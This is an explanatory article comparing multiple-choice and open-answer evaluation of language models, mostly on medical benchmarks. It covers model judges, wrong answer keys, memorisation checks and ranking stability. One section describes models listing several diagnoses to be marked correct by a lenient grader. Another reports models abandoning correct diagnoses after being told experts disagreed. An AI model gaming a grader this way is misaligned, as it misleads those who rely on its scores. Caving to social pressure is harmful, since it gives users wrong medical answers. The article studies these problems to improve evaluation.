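Evaluating 17 models by answer matching cost no more than multiple choice when DeepSeek-V3 was the matcher, and could cost less with Llama 4 Scout. Models write longer replies when they see options, partly because they retry a question when their result isn't listed. The shorter replies to open questions can save more than the matcher costs.

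### Answers written to please the matcher

Chandak and colleagues did not test whether the matcher would wrongly accept a vague answer or several answers at once. Their grading instructions allow a response to include additional correct answers. A model asked about the man with painful urination could reply "chlamydia, gonorrhoea or Mycoplasma genitalium" and might be marked correct without committing to one diagnosis.

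In *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI*, Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5 only the first 40 or so words of difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The model's top ten diagnoses included the correct one in 42% of cases, but its first diagnosis was correct in only 12%. Accepting any diagnosis on the list would therefore make measured accuracy more than three times as high as accepting only the first.

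Requiring a single final answer closes most of this loophole. Chandak and colleagues also suggest reporting multiple-choice scores as well, so that readers can be suspicious of a model that excels only under answer matching. This is a sensible check on cheating, even though multiple choice is the weaker measure.

Smaller ambiguities arise in routine use. *Humanity's Last Exam*, a very difficult set of questions in many subjects, uses o3-mini to extract each final answer and compare it with the reference. Scale AI, a data company that helped create the exam, notes that a different judge or prompt could change some verdicts, for example those that depend on how precise a number has to be.

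### Model judges in medicine

Medical answers are harder to grade than answers to competition mathematics, even for doctors. Ten physicians graded answers to 200 of Philipp's flashcards. On average, two physicians agreed on 84% of the answers, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.61. Cohen's kappa is very similar to Scott's pi, but it calculates chance agreement from each grader's own acceptance rate instead of the average of the two.

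Philipp and colleagues then compared nine model judges with the physicians' majority verdict. Gemini 3 Flash reached a kappa of 0.69, close to the 0.71 that a physician typically reached against the majority of the other nine. Gemma 3 4B reached only 0.33, so small models that match numbers well are evidently not safe choices for grading clinical answers. A majority vote of five judges was barely better than Gemini 3 Flash alone.

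The judges reported being unable to grade an answer much less often than physicians did. The typical physician declined to grade 2.7% of answers to the easiest questions and 13.7% of answers to the hardest. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini never declined.

Four of five judges also rated their own answers 8 to 16 points higher than judges from other model families did. Philipp and colleagues call this bias, but their measure doesn't correct for general leniency, so a judge that is lenient towards every model would also appear biased. Buckley and colleagues tested three leading judges for self-preference and found no systematic pattern.

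A rubric lists what a good answer should contain and how many points each item earns. This suits long answers about diagnosis or treatment but raises a different difficulty. Buckley and colleagues gave three judges the same responses and rubrics that physicians had used. The table shows the judges' average scores.

| Cases | Physicians | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
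| *New England Journal* cases | 88% | 80% | 77% | 71% |
| Landmark diagnostic cases | 74% | 59% | 74% | 57% |

On the landmark cases, the choice of judge changes the score by 17 points, enough to hide a large effect of removing the options or to make one appear where there is none. No simple adjustment would fix this, because Claude was the harshest judge on the journal cases but gave higher scores than the physicians did on a set of emergency cases. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) also reports errors in both directions. On HealthBench, a set of health conversations, one judge wrongly accepted 2.2 criteria for every one it wrongly rejected, while another leaned towards rejection.

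Training can bring a judge's grades closer to those of a particular group of doctors. Buckley and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B on 2 to 46 physician-graded cases per task. Its agreement with physicians on the journal cases rose from 82% to 92%, equal to the agreement between physicians. But a judge trained this way also learns the group's habits, including any leniency, so its agreement with the doctors doesn't prove that the grades are right.

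A stronger model isn't necessarily better at judging whether an answer matches the reference. In *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026), GPT-5 and two smaller Qwen models compared answers about medical images with reference answers. They disagreed in 55 cases. In 27 of these, GPT-5 alone rejected the answer, and an expert sided with the Qwen models in 23 of the 27. GPT-5 was probably too literal about wording.

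Evaluators therefore need to check a judge on the task they want it to grade. *AI Consilium* (2026) recommends checking each criterion separately, since a judge's ratings may match doctors' ratings for completeness but differ from them for safety. It cites a comparison of five judges in which the best one reproduced clinicians' ratings on only some of eleven criteria.

### Wrong reference answers

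None of these graders helps if the reference answer is wrong. Suppose a model knows the answers to 80 of 100 questions and guesses blindly on the rest when given four options. If all the reference answers are correct, it scores 80 on the open questions and 85 on the multiple-choice ones. If 10 reference answers chosen at random are wrong but still match a listed option, both scores fall by about 8 points, to about 72 and 77. Such errors make the model look worse but don't explain the gap between the formats.

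Wrong answer keys are a more serious problem in *Humanity's Last Exam* than in MMLU because few people can check such difficult questions. *MMLU-Pro* reports 350 wrong keys in MMLU. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) reports expert disagreement of 15.4% overall and about 18% in biology, chemistry and health, or 25% with a single reviewer. It also cites an outside audit, which estimated that about 30% of the chemistry and biology answers are probably wrong. Part of that range must come from how the checkers settled disputes, since an expert who disagrees with an answer can also be mistaken.

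The exam's physics questions have similar problems. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) closely reviewed 99 of them and found 16 reference answers that were incorrect or physically impossible.

In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to correct the whole benchmark of 2,500 questions. They accepted 668 unchanged, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Some revisions affected only the worked solution, so not all 1,143 revised questions had wrong answers. Among the questions that failed the first check, 38% of the biology and medicine answers were wrong. In physics, the checkers more often couldn't decide.

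One corrected question was about a method in which a small draft model proposes words and a larger one accepts or rejects them. It asked what fraction of the proposals should be accepted if the two models are identical. The stored answer was "less than 1", because of tiny numerical differences between computer operations, but in theory the fraction is exactly 1, so a model that gave the right answer was marked wrong.

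On the text-only questions, the corrections raised seven models' scores by 8 to 12 points. GPT-5.2 rose from 33.4% to 43.3%, and from 14.4% to 52.5% on the questions with a corrected stem or answer. The models' ranking did not change. However, some of the gain may come from how Zhai and colleagues found the errors. They used answers from leading models to identify suspicious questions and suggest repairs, and experts made the final decisions. This process is better at finding errors when models disagree with the answer key than when they share its errors.

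Anyone can run a simpler version of this check. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reviewed every multiple-choice statistics question on which at most one model's answer matched the key. It found two wrong keys among the 25 multiple-choice questions of a high-school examination, and none in the other two sets it checked.

*Medmarks* notes that some recent judge models have enough medical knowledge to correct a poor reference answer and accept a response that contradicts it. That verdict would be better for the patient, but it makes the score depend partly on the judge's knowledge, and another judge with the same references could give a different score.

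## The same questions with and without options

A paired comparison gives a model the same questions with and without answer options. Nananukul and Kejriwal's *From Small to Large* (November 2026) does this for twelve models and 2,576 four-option medical questions. The questions are the MedQA test set, 1,000 questions from MedMCQA, and 303 from MedBullets, a collection of patient cases for doctors preparing for the later US licensing examinations.

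The models answered an average of 82.3% of the questions correctly with the options and 50.9% without them, a fall of 31.3 points before rounding. GPT-5.6 Luna gave the most correct answers without options, but its score still fell from 89.8% to 65.9%. Someone relying on the higher figure would expect about one wrong answer in ten, but about one in three was wrong without the options. MedGemma 4B and 27B, which Google trained for medicine, had the largest falls, of 40.0 and 37.6 points.

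Average accuracy fell more on MedMCQA's short factual questions (from 76.3% to 40.7%) than on the patient cases in MedQA (88.0% to 59.3%) and MedBullets (78.0% to 49.6%).

### Checking the grader

Claude Sonnet 5, which was not one of the tested models, graded the open answers. It received the question, the text of the correct option and the tested model's answer. An overly strict grader would exaggerate the fall in accuracy, so Nananukul and Kejriwal checked the grading in several ways.

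The simplest check used answers that repeated a hidden option word for word. The judge accepted all 3,892 that repeated the correct option and rejected all 482 that repeated a wrong one. Across all the open answers, accepted answers contained 71% of the reference answer's wording and rejected ones contained 21%, on a measure that gives rare words more weight.

They also asked an outside expert, a licensed veterinarian, to review 50 verdicts. The expert agreed with 49 and called the other borderline, because the model had answered "DNA damage" where the key specified breaks in both strands. The expert saw each verdict and the judge's reason for it before rating it, which weakens this evidence. The sample is also small. If 11% of the judge's rejections were mistaken, a sample of 25 rejections would still contain no mistakes about one time in twenty. That error rate would put the true open accuracy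 at about 56% instead of 51%, so the judge's mistakes can explain only a small part of the fall.

### How much of the gap is guessing

A model that knows the answers to 50.9% of the questions and guesses blindly among four options on the rest would score 50.9 + 49.1/4 = 63.2%. Blind guessing therefore accounts for about 12 of the 31 points, and about 19 remain. Raman and colleagues call this remainder exploitation. The last column gives it for eight of the twelve models, calculated from their published scores.

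| Model | With options | Without options | Fall in points | Left after blind guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 89.8% | 65.9% | 23.9 | 15.4 |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 89.6% | 60.7% | 28.9 | 19.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 88.9% | 60.0% | 28.9 | 18.9 |
| MedGemma 27B | 86.1% | 48.5% | 37.6 | 24.7 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 83.3% | 46.5% | 36.8 | 23.4 |
| MedGemma 4B | 78.8% | 38.8% | 40.0 | 24.7 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 77.4% | 49.9% | 27.4 | 15.0 |
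| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% | 30.1% | 32.6 | 15.2 |
| Mean of all twelve | 82.3% | 50.9% | 31.3 | 19.1 |

### What could fill the other 19 points

Answer options can contain cues that help a model choose correctly even when it can't see the question. In *It is Too Many Options*, Singh, Alyakin and colleagues (2025) built FreeMedQA, a set of medical questions in matching multiple-choice and open versions. *Scientific Reports* later published the study as *The pitfalls of multiple-choice questions in generative AI and medical education*. The researchers tested GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 70B while hiding more and more of the question text. With all of it hidden, the models still scored an average of 6.7 points above chance on the multiple-choice version, and GPT-4o scored 37.34%. On the open version, the models were almost never right.

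If the models in *From Small to Large* guessed this well on the questions they didn't know, cues would add 3 to 6 points on top of what blind guessing adds. The figure could be higher, because models may miss cues that a trained classifier would find.

Some of the open questions had no single correct answer without their options. Nananukul and Kejriwal describe no step to remove them, and the number of questions is the same in both formats, so they evidently kept them all. NAVER's *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) gives a rough idea of how common such questions are. Its developers converted MedQA's training questions to open ones and dropped those that needed a missing image, asked for an exception or could not be answered from the question alone. This removed about 9% of the questions, leaving about 9,300 of roughly 10,200. That is probably a low estimate, because the developers checked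 only questions that an earlier step had flagged, and kept the uncertain ones.

If 9% of the 2,576 questions were impossible to answer without the options, removing them would raise open accuracy from 50.9% to 55.9% and shrink the unexplained remainder by about 4 points. The share of such questions is probably higher in MedMCQA. A physician who reviewed samples of its questions for *Medmarks* found one that reads only "Blockers are indicated in", followed by phobia, schizophrenia, anxiety and mania. The physician supposed it meant beta-blockers. A model that sees the options can infer this because beta-blockers relieve the physical symptoms of anxiety. Without the options, "high blood pressure" would be a sensible answer, but a judge comparing it with the key would mark it wrong.

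When given options, a model may recognise a diagnosis that it would not have thought of. The options also eliminate some plausible answers. For the man with painful urination, "gonorrhoea" is a plausible answer to the open question, but it is not among the options.

The table lists these estimates. They overlap, and the last row is what remains of the 31 points, so the figures are only approximate.

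| Source of the gap | Points | Based on |
|---|---|---|
| Blind guessing | 12 | The guessing formula |
| Cues in the options alone | 3–6 | FreeMedQA with the questions hidden |
| Questions that need their options | 4 or more | Share dropped from MedQA's training questions |
| Correct answers that the judge rejected | 0–4 | The expert's review of 25 rejections |
| Elimination, partial knowledge and differences in reasoning | 5–12 | Subtraction |

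People also score lower without the options. On FreeMedQA, human accuracy fell by 22.29 points, while the three models' accuracy fell by an average of 39.43 points. Some of the fall therefore comes from the questions themselves. The 17-point difference suggests that these models depended on the options more than people did, but the size of each fall also depends on how high the group scored to begin with.

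### Shorter answers when the options are missing

Nananukul and Kejriwal write that only the options changed between the two conditions, but the amount of text the models produced seems to have changed too. Without options, MedGemma 27B used about 180 tokens (words or parts of words) per question, including the question itself, so it can have written little more than a bare answer. With options, it used about 1,600, though this count includes the options and, for the PubMedQA questions, a research abstract.

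The two MedGemma models and Qwen 3.5 9B had the largest falls in accuracy and also the largest drops in token use, about 90%. Token use dropped by 70% for GPT-5.6 Luna and 25% for Qwen 3.7 Plus. The supplement notes that Qwen 3.5 9B used its reasoning mode when it had the options. Turning that mode off lowers its multiple-choice score by about three points, which is small compared with a 37-point fall, but reasoning may help more when a model has to find the answer itself.

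The MedGemma models may have done badly partly because they answered open questions without working through them, which weakens the study's suggestion that medical training makes models rely more on the options. On MedBullets alone, MedGemma 4B lost 28.4 points, exactly the average fall. *Pareto-Optimized Open-Source LLMs for Healthcare via Context Retrieval* (2024), an older comparison, also counts against that suggestion. It reports that the medically trained Aloe-Beta models lost relatively little accuracy on an open version of MedQA.

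### Rebuilding the question from its options

These question sets are public, so models may have seen them in training. To check for signs of this, Nananukul and Kejriwal showed each model only the four options and asked it to write the original question. Claude Sonnet 5 then judged whether the result tested the same thing as the original. Qwen 3.7 Plus succeeded on 26.8% of the questions, GPT-5.6 Luna on 25.9% and Llama 3.1 8B on 9.3%. The judge accepted 119 of 120 paraphrases of real questions and none of 156 randomly matched pairs, so it was not simply lenient.

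A model can often work out a question from its options, so a success rate of a quarter is less surprising than it sounds. For example, the question is easy to guess from the four options about stopping metformin before a scan. The test also counted a guess as a success if it had the same target as the original question, even when the wording was different.

The supplement supports this reading. Two independent runs of Claude Opus 5.5 examined 120 of the successful reconstructions. Both judged that a model could have inferred 107 of them from the options and ordinary textbook knowledge, and neither found one that reproduced a distinctive detail of the original case. This check is weakened by the reconstruction prompt, which told the models not to invent patient details and so gave them little reason to include remembered ones.

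Another check avoided the problem by giving the models the first half of each of 180 questions and asking them to finish the text. Some prompts also named the source, which should have helped if the models had memorised the questions. Naming it made almost no difference to how closely their text matched the real second half (an average of 22.4 on a 100-point scale of overlap, compared with 22.3). The models came close to the exact wording in 10 of 2,160 attempts with the source named and 4 of 2,160 without. This doesn't rule out looser familiarity, such as having learned that a certain set of symptoms goes with a certain answer.

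The models scored higher on the questions they could rebuild, by 7.4 points with options (88.4% compared with 81.0%) and by 14.5 points without them (62.9% compared with 48.4%). At first sight, familiarity helped about twice as much without options.

Most of that doubling comes from measuring in percentage points. With the options, scores are close to the maximum, which leaves less room for a difference, and lucky guesses raise the weaker group's score more than the stronger group's. Blind guessing alone would shrink a 14.5-point difference to 10.9. The odds of a correct answer (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong) have no maximum. They were about 1.8 times higher for the questions a model could rebuild, both with and without the options.

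The advantage also seems to come more from the questions than from models having memorised them. When the researchers compared different models on the same question, those that could rebuild it were hardly more likely to answer it correctly. A question about a well-known textbook fact is easier both to rebuild and to answer. Memorisation would explain the fall poorly in any case, since a model that had memorised a question and its answer could write the answer without seeing the options.

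### Other paired comparisons

Other studies have found both smaller and larger falls in accuracy. *ROUNDS* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on diagnostic cases. In *The Performance of DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 3 in Complex Medical Scenarios* (Bajwa, Hoyt and colleagues, 2026), clinicians graded the open answers. The oldest comparison here is *ChatGPT's performance in German OB/GYN exams* (Riedel, Kaefinger and colleagues, 2023).

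| Study | Date | Models | Questions | With options | Without options |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Riedel and colleagues | December 2023 | ChatGPT | 46 obstetrics and gynaecology cases (41 without options) | 84.8% | 80.5% |
| Singh and colleagues | March 2025 | GPT-4o, GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B | FreeMedQA | Average fall of 39.43 points | |
| Bajwa and colleagues | 2026 | DeepSeek R1 | 162 MMLU-Pro medical questions | 86.4% | 80.9% |
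| Bajwa and colleagues | 2026 | Gemini 3 Pro | The same 162 | 90.7% | 88.9% |
| Fang and colleagues | November 2026 | Seven, including GPT-5-mini | 1,035 diagnostic cases | 76.9% | 57.0% |
| *From Small to Large* | November 2026 | Twelve, including GPT-5.6 Luna | 2,576 medical questions | 82.3% | 50.9% |

Accuracy drops by 2 to 39 points across the studies when the options are removed. The studies test different models, but they also differ in their questions, prompts and grading, which can greatly change the size of the drop even for a single model. MedGemma 27B lost 36 points on MedQA in *From Small to Large* (92.0% to 56.1%) but only 11 in *ROUNDS* (75.3% to 64.2%).

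### Why *ROUNDS* found a smaller fall

In *ROUNDS*, Fang and colleagues gave each model a case in pieces over several turns of a conversation and asked for the diagnosis at the end. When they provided options, they told the model to return only its answer and a confidence figure. Without options, the model could briefly explain its reasoning before naming a disease. This is nearly the reverse of *From Small to Large*, where the MedGemma models wrote much more when they had the options. Barring explanations probably lowered the multiple-choice scores in *ROUNDS* and so narrowed the gap between the two formats.

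In *ROUNDS*, the two MedGemma models had the smallest drops of the seven, at about 15 and 12 points across all the cases. The smaller MedGemma model was a newer version than the 4B model in the other study. The two studies give no good reason to think that medical training in itself makes a model more dependent on options.

The size of the fall also depends on which questions are used. The MedMCQA questions in *ROUNDS* all ask for a diagnosis, and such questions usually have a definite answer without the options. Accuracy on these fell by an average of 14.1 points, compared with 35.6 on the general sample of MedMCQA questions in *From Small to Large*. The models were mostly different, but GPT-OSS 20B was tested in both studies and lost 23 points on the diagnostic questions and 34 on the general ones. The largest average fall in *ROUNDS* was on 100 public dermatology cases, where accuracy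 dropped from 79.7% to 44.3%. On another set of dermatology cases, GPT-5-mini answered every question correctly with the options and 84.8% of them without.

The grading in *ROUNDS* was probably too generous. A program first compared each open diagnosis with the listed options. If that didn't settle it, GPT-5-mini was shown the options and decided which one, if any, the diagnosis matched. Average open accuracy was 35.0% with the program alone and 57.0% with GPT-5-mini's decisions included. Two resident physicians then reviewed 70 of those decisions without knowing the correct answers. They confirmed only 68.7% of the matches GPT-5-mini had accepted, but found just one valid match it had missed.

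A judge that sees the answer options can use them to count a vague answer as correct. If about a third of the 22 points that the judge added were undeserved, the true accuracy on open questions would be close to 50%, a fall of about 27 points. That accuracy estimate may be slightly too low, because some of the disputed answers were more specific forms of the correct diagnosis.

### Correct diagnoses that a model then gives up

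*ROUNDS* also tested whether models kept a correct open diagnosis. After a model answered, the researchers told it that either several experienced clinicians or several neighbours without medical training favoured a particular wrong diagnosis. They added no medical facts and allowed the model to abstain.

GPT-5-mini got 72.9% of the cases right before any advice, 72.8% after the neighbours' opinion and 58.7% after the clinicians' opinion. The accuracy of the medical model Med42-8B fell from 46.2% to 7.7% after the clinicians' opinion. When GPT-5-mini replaced a right diagnosis with a wrong one after the clinicians' opinion, it chose the suggested disease 87.9% of the time.

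Unlike the neighbours' message, the clinicians' message also described an independent review of the case. In a further test, Fang and colleagues kept the wording the same and changed only who held the opinion. GPT-5-mini's accuracy was still lower with clinicians (64.9%) than with neighbours (71.8%). Deferring to several experts is sometimes sensible, and a model cannot check whether they exist. But the result means even accuracy on open questions can overestimate how often a model ends a conversation with the right answer.

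### The small fall for Gemini 3 Pro

Bajwa and colleagues tested models on 162 professional medicine questions from MMLU-Pro, with and without the answer options, of which there were up to ten per question. Gemini 3 Pro got 147 right with the options and 144 without, while DeepSeek R1 got 140 right with them and 131 without. Neither difference was statistically significant. With so few questions, the true drop for Gemini could be as large as about seven percentage points, but a drop of 24 points, like GPT-5.6 Luna's, would be very unlikely under these conditions.

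The error counts also show how well a multiple-choice answer predicted the open answer to the same question.

| Model | Right with options | Also right when open | Wrong with options | Right when open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 147 | 136 (93%) | 15 | 8 (53%) |
| DeepSeek R1 | 140 | 126 (90%) | 22 | 5 (23%) |

For both models, a correct answer with options was a good predictor of a correct answer without them. A wrong answer was a much poorer predictor for Gemini, which got more than half of those questions right without options. Some of these changes may be ordinary variation between runs, since each model answered each question only once per format.

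Several features of the study probably made the gap small. The open prompt asked for a diagnosis and a list of alternatives, which gave the model more chances to mention the right disease. Clinicians on the research team graded the answers, usually one clinician per answer, and accepted clear synonyms. The researchers ran both models through the chat website of Perplexity, an AI search company. Gemini cited an average of 22.5 references per open answer, so it probably searched the web, where these questions and their answers are public.

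Strict comparison with the answer key may have underrated the open answers. The clinicians considered 17 of Gemini's 18 open errors reasonable answers that differed from the keyed option. If they were right, only one of its 162 open answers was a clear mistake. This fits the idea that a good part of the gap for strong models comes from the questions and their keys. However, the clinicians knew the keyed answers and no blinded reviewer checked their judgments, so the exact count is somewhat uncertain.

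### An early result from Germany

An earlier test also found a small fall in accuracy without options. In February 2023, Riedel and colleagues gave ChatGPT questions from an obstetrics and gynaecology course at the Technical University of Munich. It answered 39 of 46 patient cases correctly (85%) with five options each. They then removed the options and dropped five questions that asked for the incorrect statement, because they couldn't grade them. ChatGPT answered 33 of the remaining 41 correctly (80%). The researchers concluded that it maintained its performance without the options.

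The 84.8% and 80.5% scores cover slightly different sets of questions. ChatGPT's score with options on the 41 questions that remained was between 82.9% and 95.1%, depending on how many of the five dropped questions it had answered correctly. Its score on identical questions therefore fell by between 2 and 15 points, and the study is too small to give a more precise estimate. The course questions were also short and direct, averaging 23 words, and the students answered 83.1% of them correctly.

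### Whether the gap shrinks as models improve

The best models lose fewer points when the options are removed. In *From Small to Large*, each developer's larger model led its smaller one by an average of 10.1 points with options and 13.4 without, so the larger models lost about three points less. However, stronger models also have fewer questions to guess on. After subtracting the effect of blind guessing, the average loss was 19.1 points for both the six larger models and the six smaller ones. This suggests that a model that knows more relies less on lucky guesses but gains about as much from the options in other ways.

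Comparisons over time are less reliable. Without options, the older models tested on FreeMedQA lost 39 points, the newer ones in *From Small to Large* lost 31, and Gemini 3 Pro lost 2. These results are weak evidence of steady improvement, because ChatGPT's fall in 2023 was also small and each study used different questions and grading. Within *From Small to Large*, the five models released in 2026 lost between 24 and 37 points, while Llama 3.1 8B, from July 2024, lost 33. Accuracy also fell outside medicine, from 86.9% to about 70% on the news questions in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026).

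Some questions in these sets cannot be answered without their options, so even a perfect doctor would score lower when the options are removed. A fair test of whether the gap between formats is shrinking would exclude those questions, give old and new models the same chance to reason in both formats, and grade all answers the same way.

The strongest current models are missing from these medical comparisons. None of the studies tested a GPT-6 model, a Gemini model newer than 3 Pro, or any Claude model in both formats. Fang and colleagues gave 50 open cases to Claude Sonnet 4.6, which got 78% right, but they report no multiple-choice score for it. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 96.86% on MedQA. It would score about 71% on open questions if the options helped it as much as they helped the average model in *From Small to Large*, and about 95% if they helped it as little as they helped Gemini 3 Pro.

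## Whether models keep their ranking

A multiple-choice score that is 20 points too high can still help a hospital choose between two models, because the hospital mainly needs to know which one answers more questions correctly. The answer options may raise the weaker model's score more than the stronger model's, but this changes the ranking only if the difference is larger than the real gap between them.

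### Two studies in which the order mostly held

*EHRNote-ChatQA* (Kim, Yeo and colleagues, 2026) tested models on discharge summaries, which doctors write when a patient leaves hospital. The model receives all of a patient's summaries and answers a series of linked questions, such as what symptoms led to the admission and what the tests found. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the questions and five options for each, and 12 medical experts reviewed them.

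For 200 of the 967 conversations, the researchers also asked 23 models the questions without answer options. GPT-5.4 graded the answers, using the patient's records and a reference answer, and could give half marks. Every model scored lower on the open questions, by 7 to 30 points. But the two sets of scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.948, where 1 means the scores lie exactly on a rising straight line. The Spearman correlation, which compares the models' rankings, was 0.879.

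Kim and colleagues conclude that multiple choice is a practical way to run their test, which seems fair for a broad comparison of models. However, the model is given records that contain the answers, so the result is weaker evidence about questions a model has to answer from memory.

*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* found no change in ranking. On one day in April 2026, the researchers asked six chatbots with web search about that day's BBC news in six languages, with and without five answer options. Accuracy fell from 86.9% with the options to between 70.2% and 71.1% without them, depending on which of three model judges graded the open answers. The ranking matched the multiple-choice ranking under all three judges. Six models can finish in 720 different orders, so the match is very unlikely to be due to luck alone.

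These six chatbots' multiple-choice scores were far apart, though, ranging from 69.0% for GPT-4o mini to 95.6% for Gemini 3 Flash in the two-week main test. GPT-4o mini's score also fell the most when the options were removed (22 points, compared with 13 for Grok 4 and 11 for Gemini 3 Pro), which put it further behind. In the medical comparison in *From Small to Large*, larger models also led smaller ones by more when the questions were open-ended.

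The order of the top models is less certain. Gemini 3 Flash led Grok 4 by only 0.6 points over the two weeks, and a single question in the one-day comparison counted for 0.7 points. Gemini 3 Pro answered only 100 of the 150 questions, in four of the six languages.

### Models that rose and fell on GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro

Chandak and colleagues found that the ranking of 17 models on their filtered questions changed clearly when the models had to write their own answers. On MMLU-Pro, R1-Distill Llama 70B and Gemma 3 27B fell considerably. On GPQA Diamond, WizardLM 2 and Llama 4 Scout fell the most. Three small commercial models, GPT-4.1 Nano, GPT-4o Mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, moved up.

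The researchers suggest that companies tune their commercial models for chat, where people rarely supply answer options, while some developers of open models judge their models by multiple-choice scores. That is plausible, but they did not test it. R1-Distill Llama 70B may also have fallen because it is a reasoning model and could no longer check its work against the options.

The choice of grader doesn't explain the changes in rank. Chandak and colleagues repeated the grading with three different models, and none of the differences in rank was statistically significant. Chance explains some of the smaller changes, because a score of 60% on the 126 GPQA Diamond questions has a margin of error of about nine points. The researchers used a significance test to separate the larger changes from chance variation.

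The choice of questions also affected the ranking. Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-32B also dropped considerably on the full MMLU-Pro set, but not on the filtered questions. Chandak and colleagues argue that questions that can't be answered without their options only add noise to a ranking. But such questions may favor models that are better at guessing what the examiner had in mind, so the filtered ranking is safer.

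### A compressed model that can still pick the answer

Developers often compress a model to make it cheaper to run, then use multiple-choice tests to check that it still works. Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Benchmark Illusion*, tested whether that check is good enough. They pruned Qwen3-8B, removing half of the numbers it had learned in training.

The original and pruned models answered the same 200 questions in each of nine languages, and each question came with a passage to read. The models wrote short answers in the open format. In the multiple-choice format, a program selected the answer to which the model assigned the highest probability out of the four listed.

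Multiple-choice accuracy fell only from 90.0% to 86.8%, while accuracy on open answers, measured on half of the questions, fell from 46.9% to 37.8%. Because the two formats started from very different levels, Wen and colleagues also divided each format's drop by the accuracy it could have lost. By this measure, the average loss was 0.05 for multiple choice and 0.21 for open answers.

They then looked only at questions that the original model had answered correctly in both formats. The table shows how many of these the pruned model still answered correctly with options but not without them.

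| Language | Correct only with options after pruning |
|---|---|
| English | 12% |
| Russian | 34% |
| Arabic | 35% |
| Swahili | 39% |
| Bengali | 50% |

The pruned model often still had the right answer among its likely replies. When the researchers drew ten answers per question instead of taking the most likely one, at least one was right for 56.3% of questions, compared with 57.0% before pruning. Showing the model one solved example also narrowed the gap between the original and pruned versions, from 23.5 to 5.5 points in Swahili.

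Some of the measured damage may be a change in how the model words its answers. The grading program checked for the exact wording of the reference answer. The original model answered "Around 1427" when asked when the Azores were discovered, and the pruned one answered "the 15th century", which is vaguer but consistent with the reference.

The pattern also appeared in pruned versions of Mistral-7B and Phi-3-mini, but in the smaller Qwen3 models, pruning lowered multiple-choice accuracy at least as much as open-answer accuracy. The study covers heavy pruning and short reading questions, so its results may not apply to every compressed model. Still, a developer who tests with multiple choice could see a three-point loss when users asking open questions would see a nine-point loss. Such a model could stay ahead of an unpruned model on a multiple-choice leaderboard even if the unpruned model gives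 better open answers.

### Wide and narrow groups of models

Even when the correlation across many models is near 1, models with similar scores can change order frequently. In the imaginary example below, each model's open score is 20 points below its multiple-choice score, plus or minus up to 4 points. The two sets of models have the same deviations and differ only in the spread of their multiple-choice scores.

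| Wide set | With options | Open | Narrow set | With options | Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 34 | F | 88 | 72 |
| B | 60 | 36 | G | 89 | 65 |
| C | 70 | 50 | H | 90 | 70 |
| D | 80 | 56 | I | 91 | 67 |
| E | 90 | 74 | J | 92 | 76 |

The correlation is 0.97 in the wide set and 0.37 in the narrow one. In the wide set, neighbouring models are 10 points apart, so a deviation of 4 points in either direction never changes the order. In the narrow set, they are 1 point apart, and model F rises from last place to second.

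A formula gives the same result. Let σ be the standard deviation of the multiple-choice scores, b the number of points by which the open score rises for each extra multiple-choice point, and s the standard deviation of the open scores around that line. Then:

r = bσ/√(b²σ² + s²)

In the example, b is 1 and the scatter, s, is 3.6 in both sets, but the spread between models, σ, is 14.1 in the wide set and 1.4 in the narrow one. A high correlation therefore requires only that the spread is large compared with the scatter.

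The models in *EHRNote-ChatQA* had a very wide spread, with multiple-choice scores from 43.3% to 97.9%. Among the 13 that scored at least 87%, the correlation calculated from the published scores falls from 0.95 to 0.66. Among the six between 91% and 95%, it is about zero:

| Model | With options | Open |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill Llama 70B | 94.8% | 74.7% |
| Qwen3-30B | 92.8% | 71.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 92.8% | 75.7% |
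| GPT-5.4 mini | 92.4% | 85.5% |
| R1-Distill Qwen 32B | 92.0% | 61.9% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 91.1% | 76.9% |

The multiple-choice scores of GPT-5.4 mini and R1-Distill Qwen 32B differ by less than half a point, but their open scores differ by nearly 24 points. GPT-5.4 mini's open score may be inflated, since the judge was a larger model from the same family.

How often the leader of a pair changes is a more practical measure for someone choosing a model. The 23 models form 253 pairs, which the next table groups by the size of the multiple-choice lead.

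| Lead with options | Pairs | Pairs in which the other model led on open questions |
|---|---|---|
| Under 2 points | 27 | 15 (56%) |
| 2 to 5 points | 44 | 15 (34%) |
| 5 to 10 points | 42 | 8 (19%) |
| Over 10 points | 140 | 0 |

Models that led by under two points stayed ahead no more often than chance would predict, while those that led by over ten points always stayed ahead. Over half of the pairs were more than ten points apart, which is why the overall correlation was so high.

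Ministral 3 14B accounts for 8 of the 38 reversals, ranking 13th with answer options and 5th without. Kim and colleagues report that it often returned an empty reply to the first question of a conversation, which lowered its multiple-choice score for reasons unrelated to its knowledge.

### Equal scores from different questions

Two models can also tie without being interchangeable. Suppose that models M and N each answer 80 of the same 100 questions correctly:

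| | N right | N wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| M right | 65 | 15 | 80 |
| M wrong | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

M and N have the same score but differ on 30 questions, with each answering 15 correctly that the other gets wrong. Scott's pi, which corrects agreement for chance, is only 0.06, so knowing which questions M gets right barely helps predict which ones N gets right. If M's 15 questions are about drug doses and N's are about anatomy, a pharmacist should prefer M despite the tie.

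The questions on which two models differ also show how easily chance could produce a lead. If models M and N differed on 30 questions, with M alone right on 18 and N alone right on 12, M might lead by 83 to 77. But two equally good models would produce a split at least that uneven about 36% of the time. Readers can't check this when evaluators publish only total scores.

### The Spanish specialty examinations

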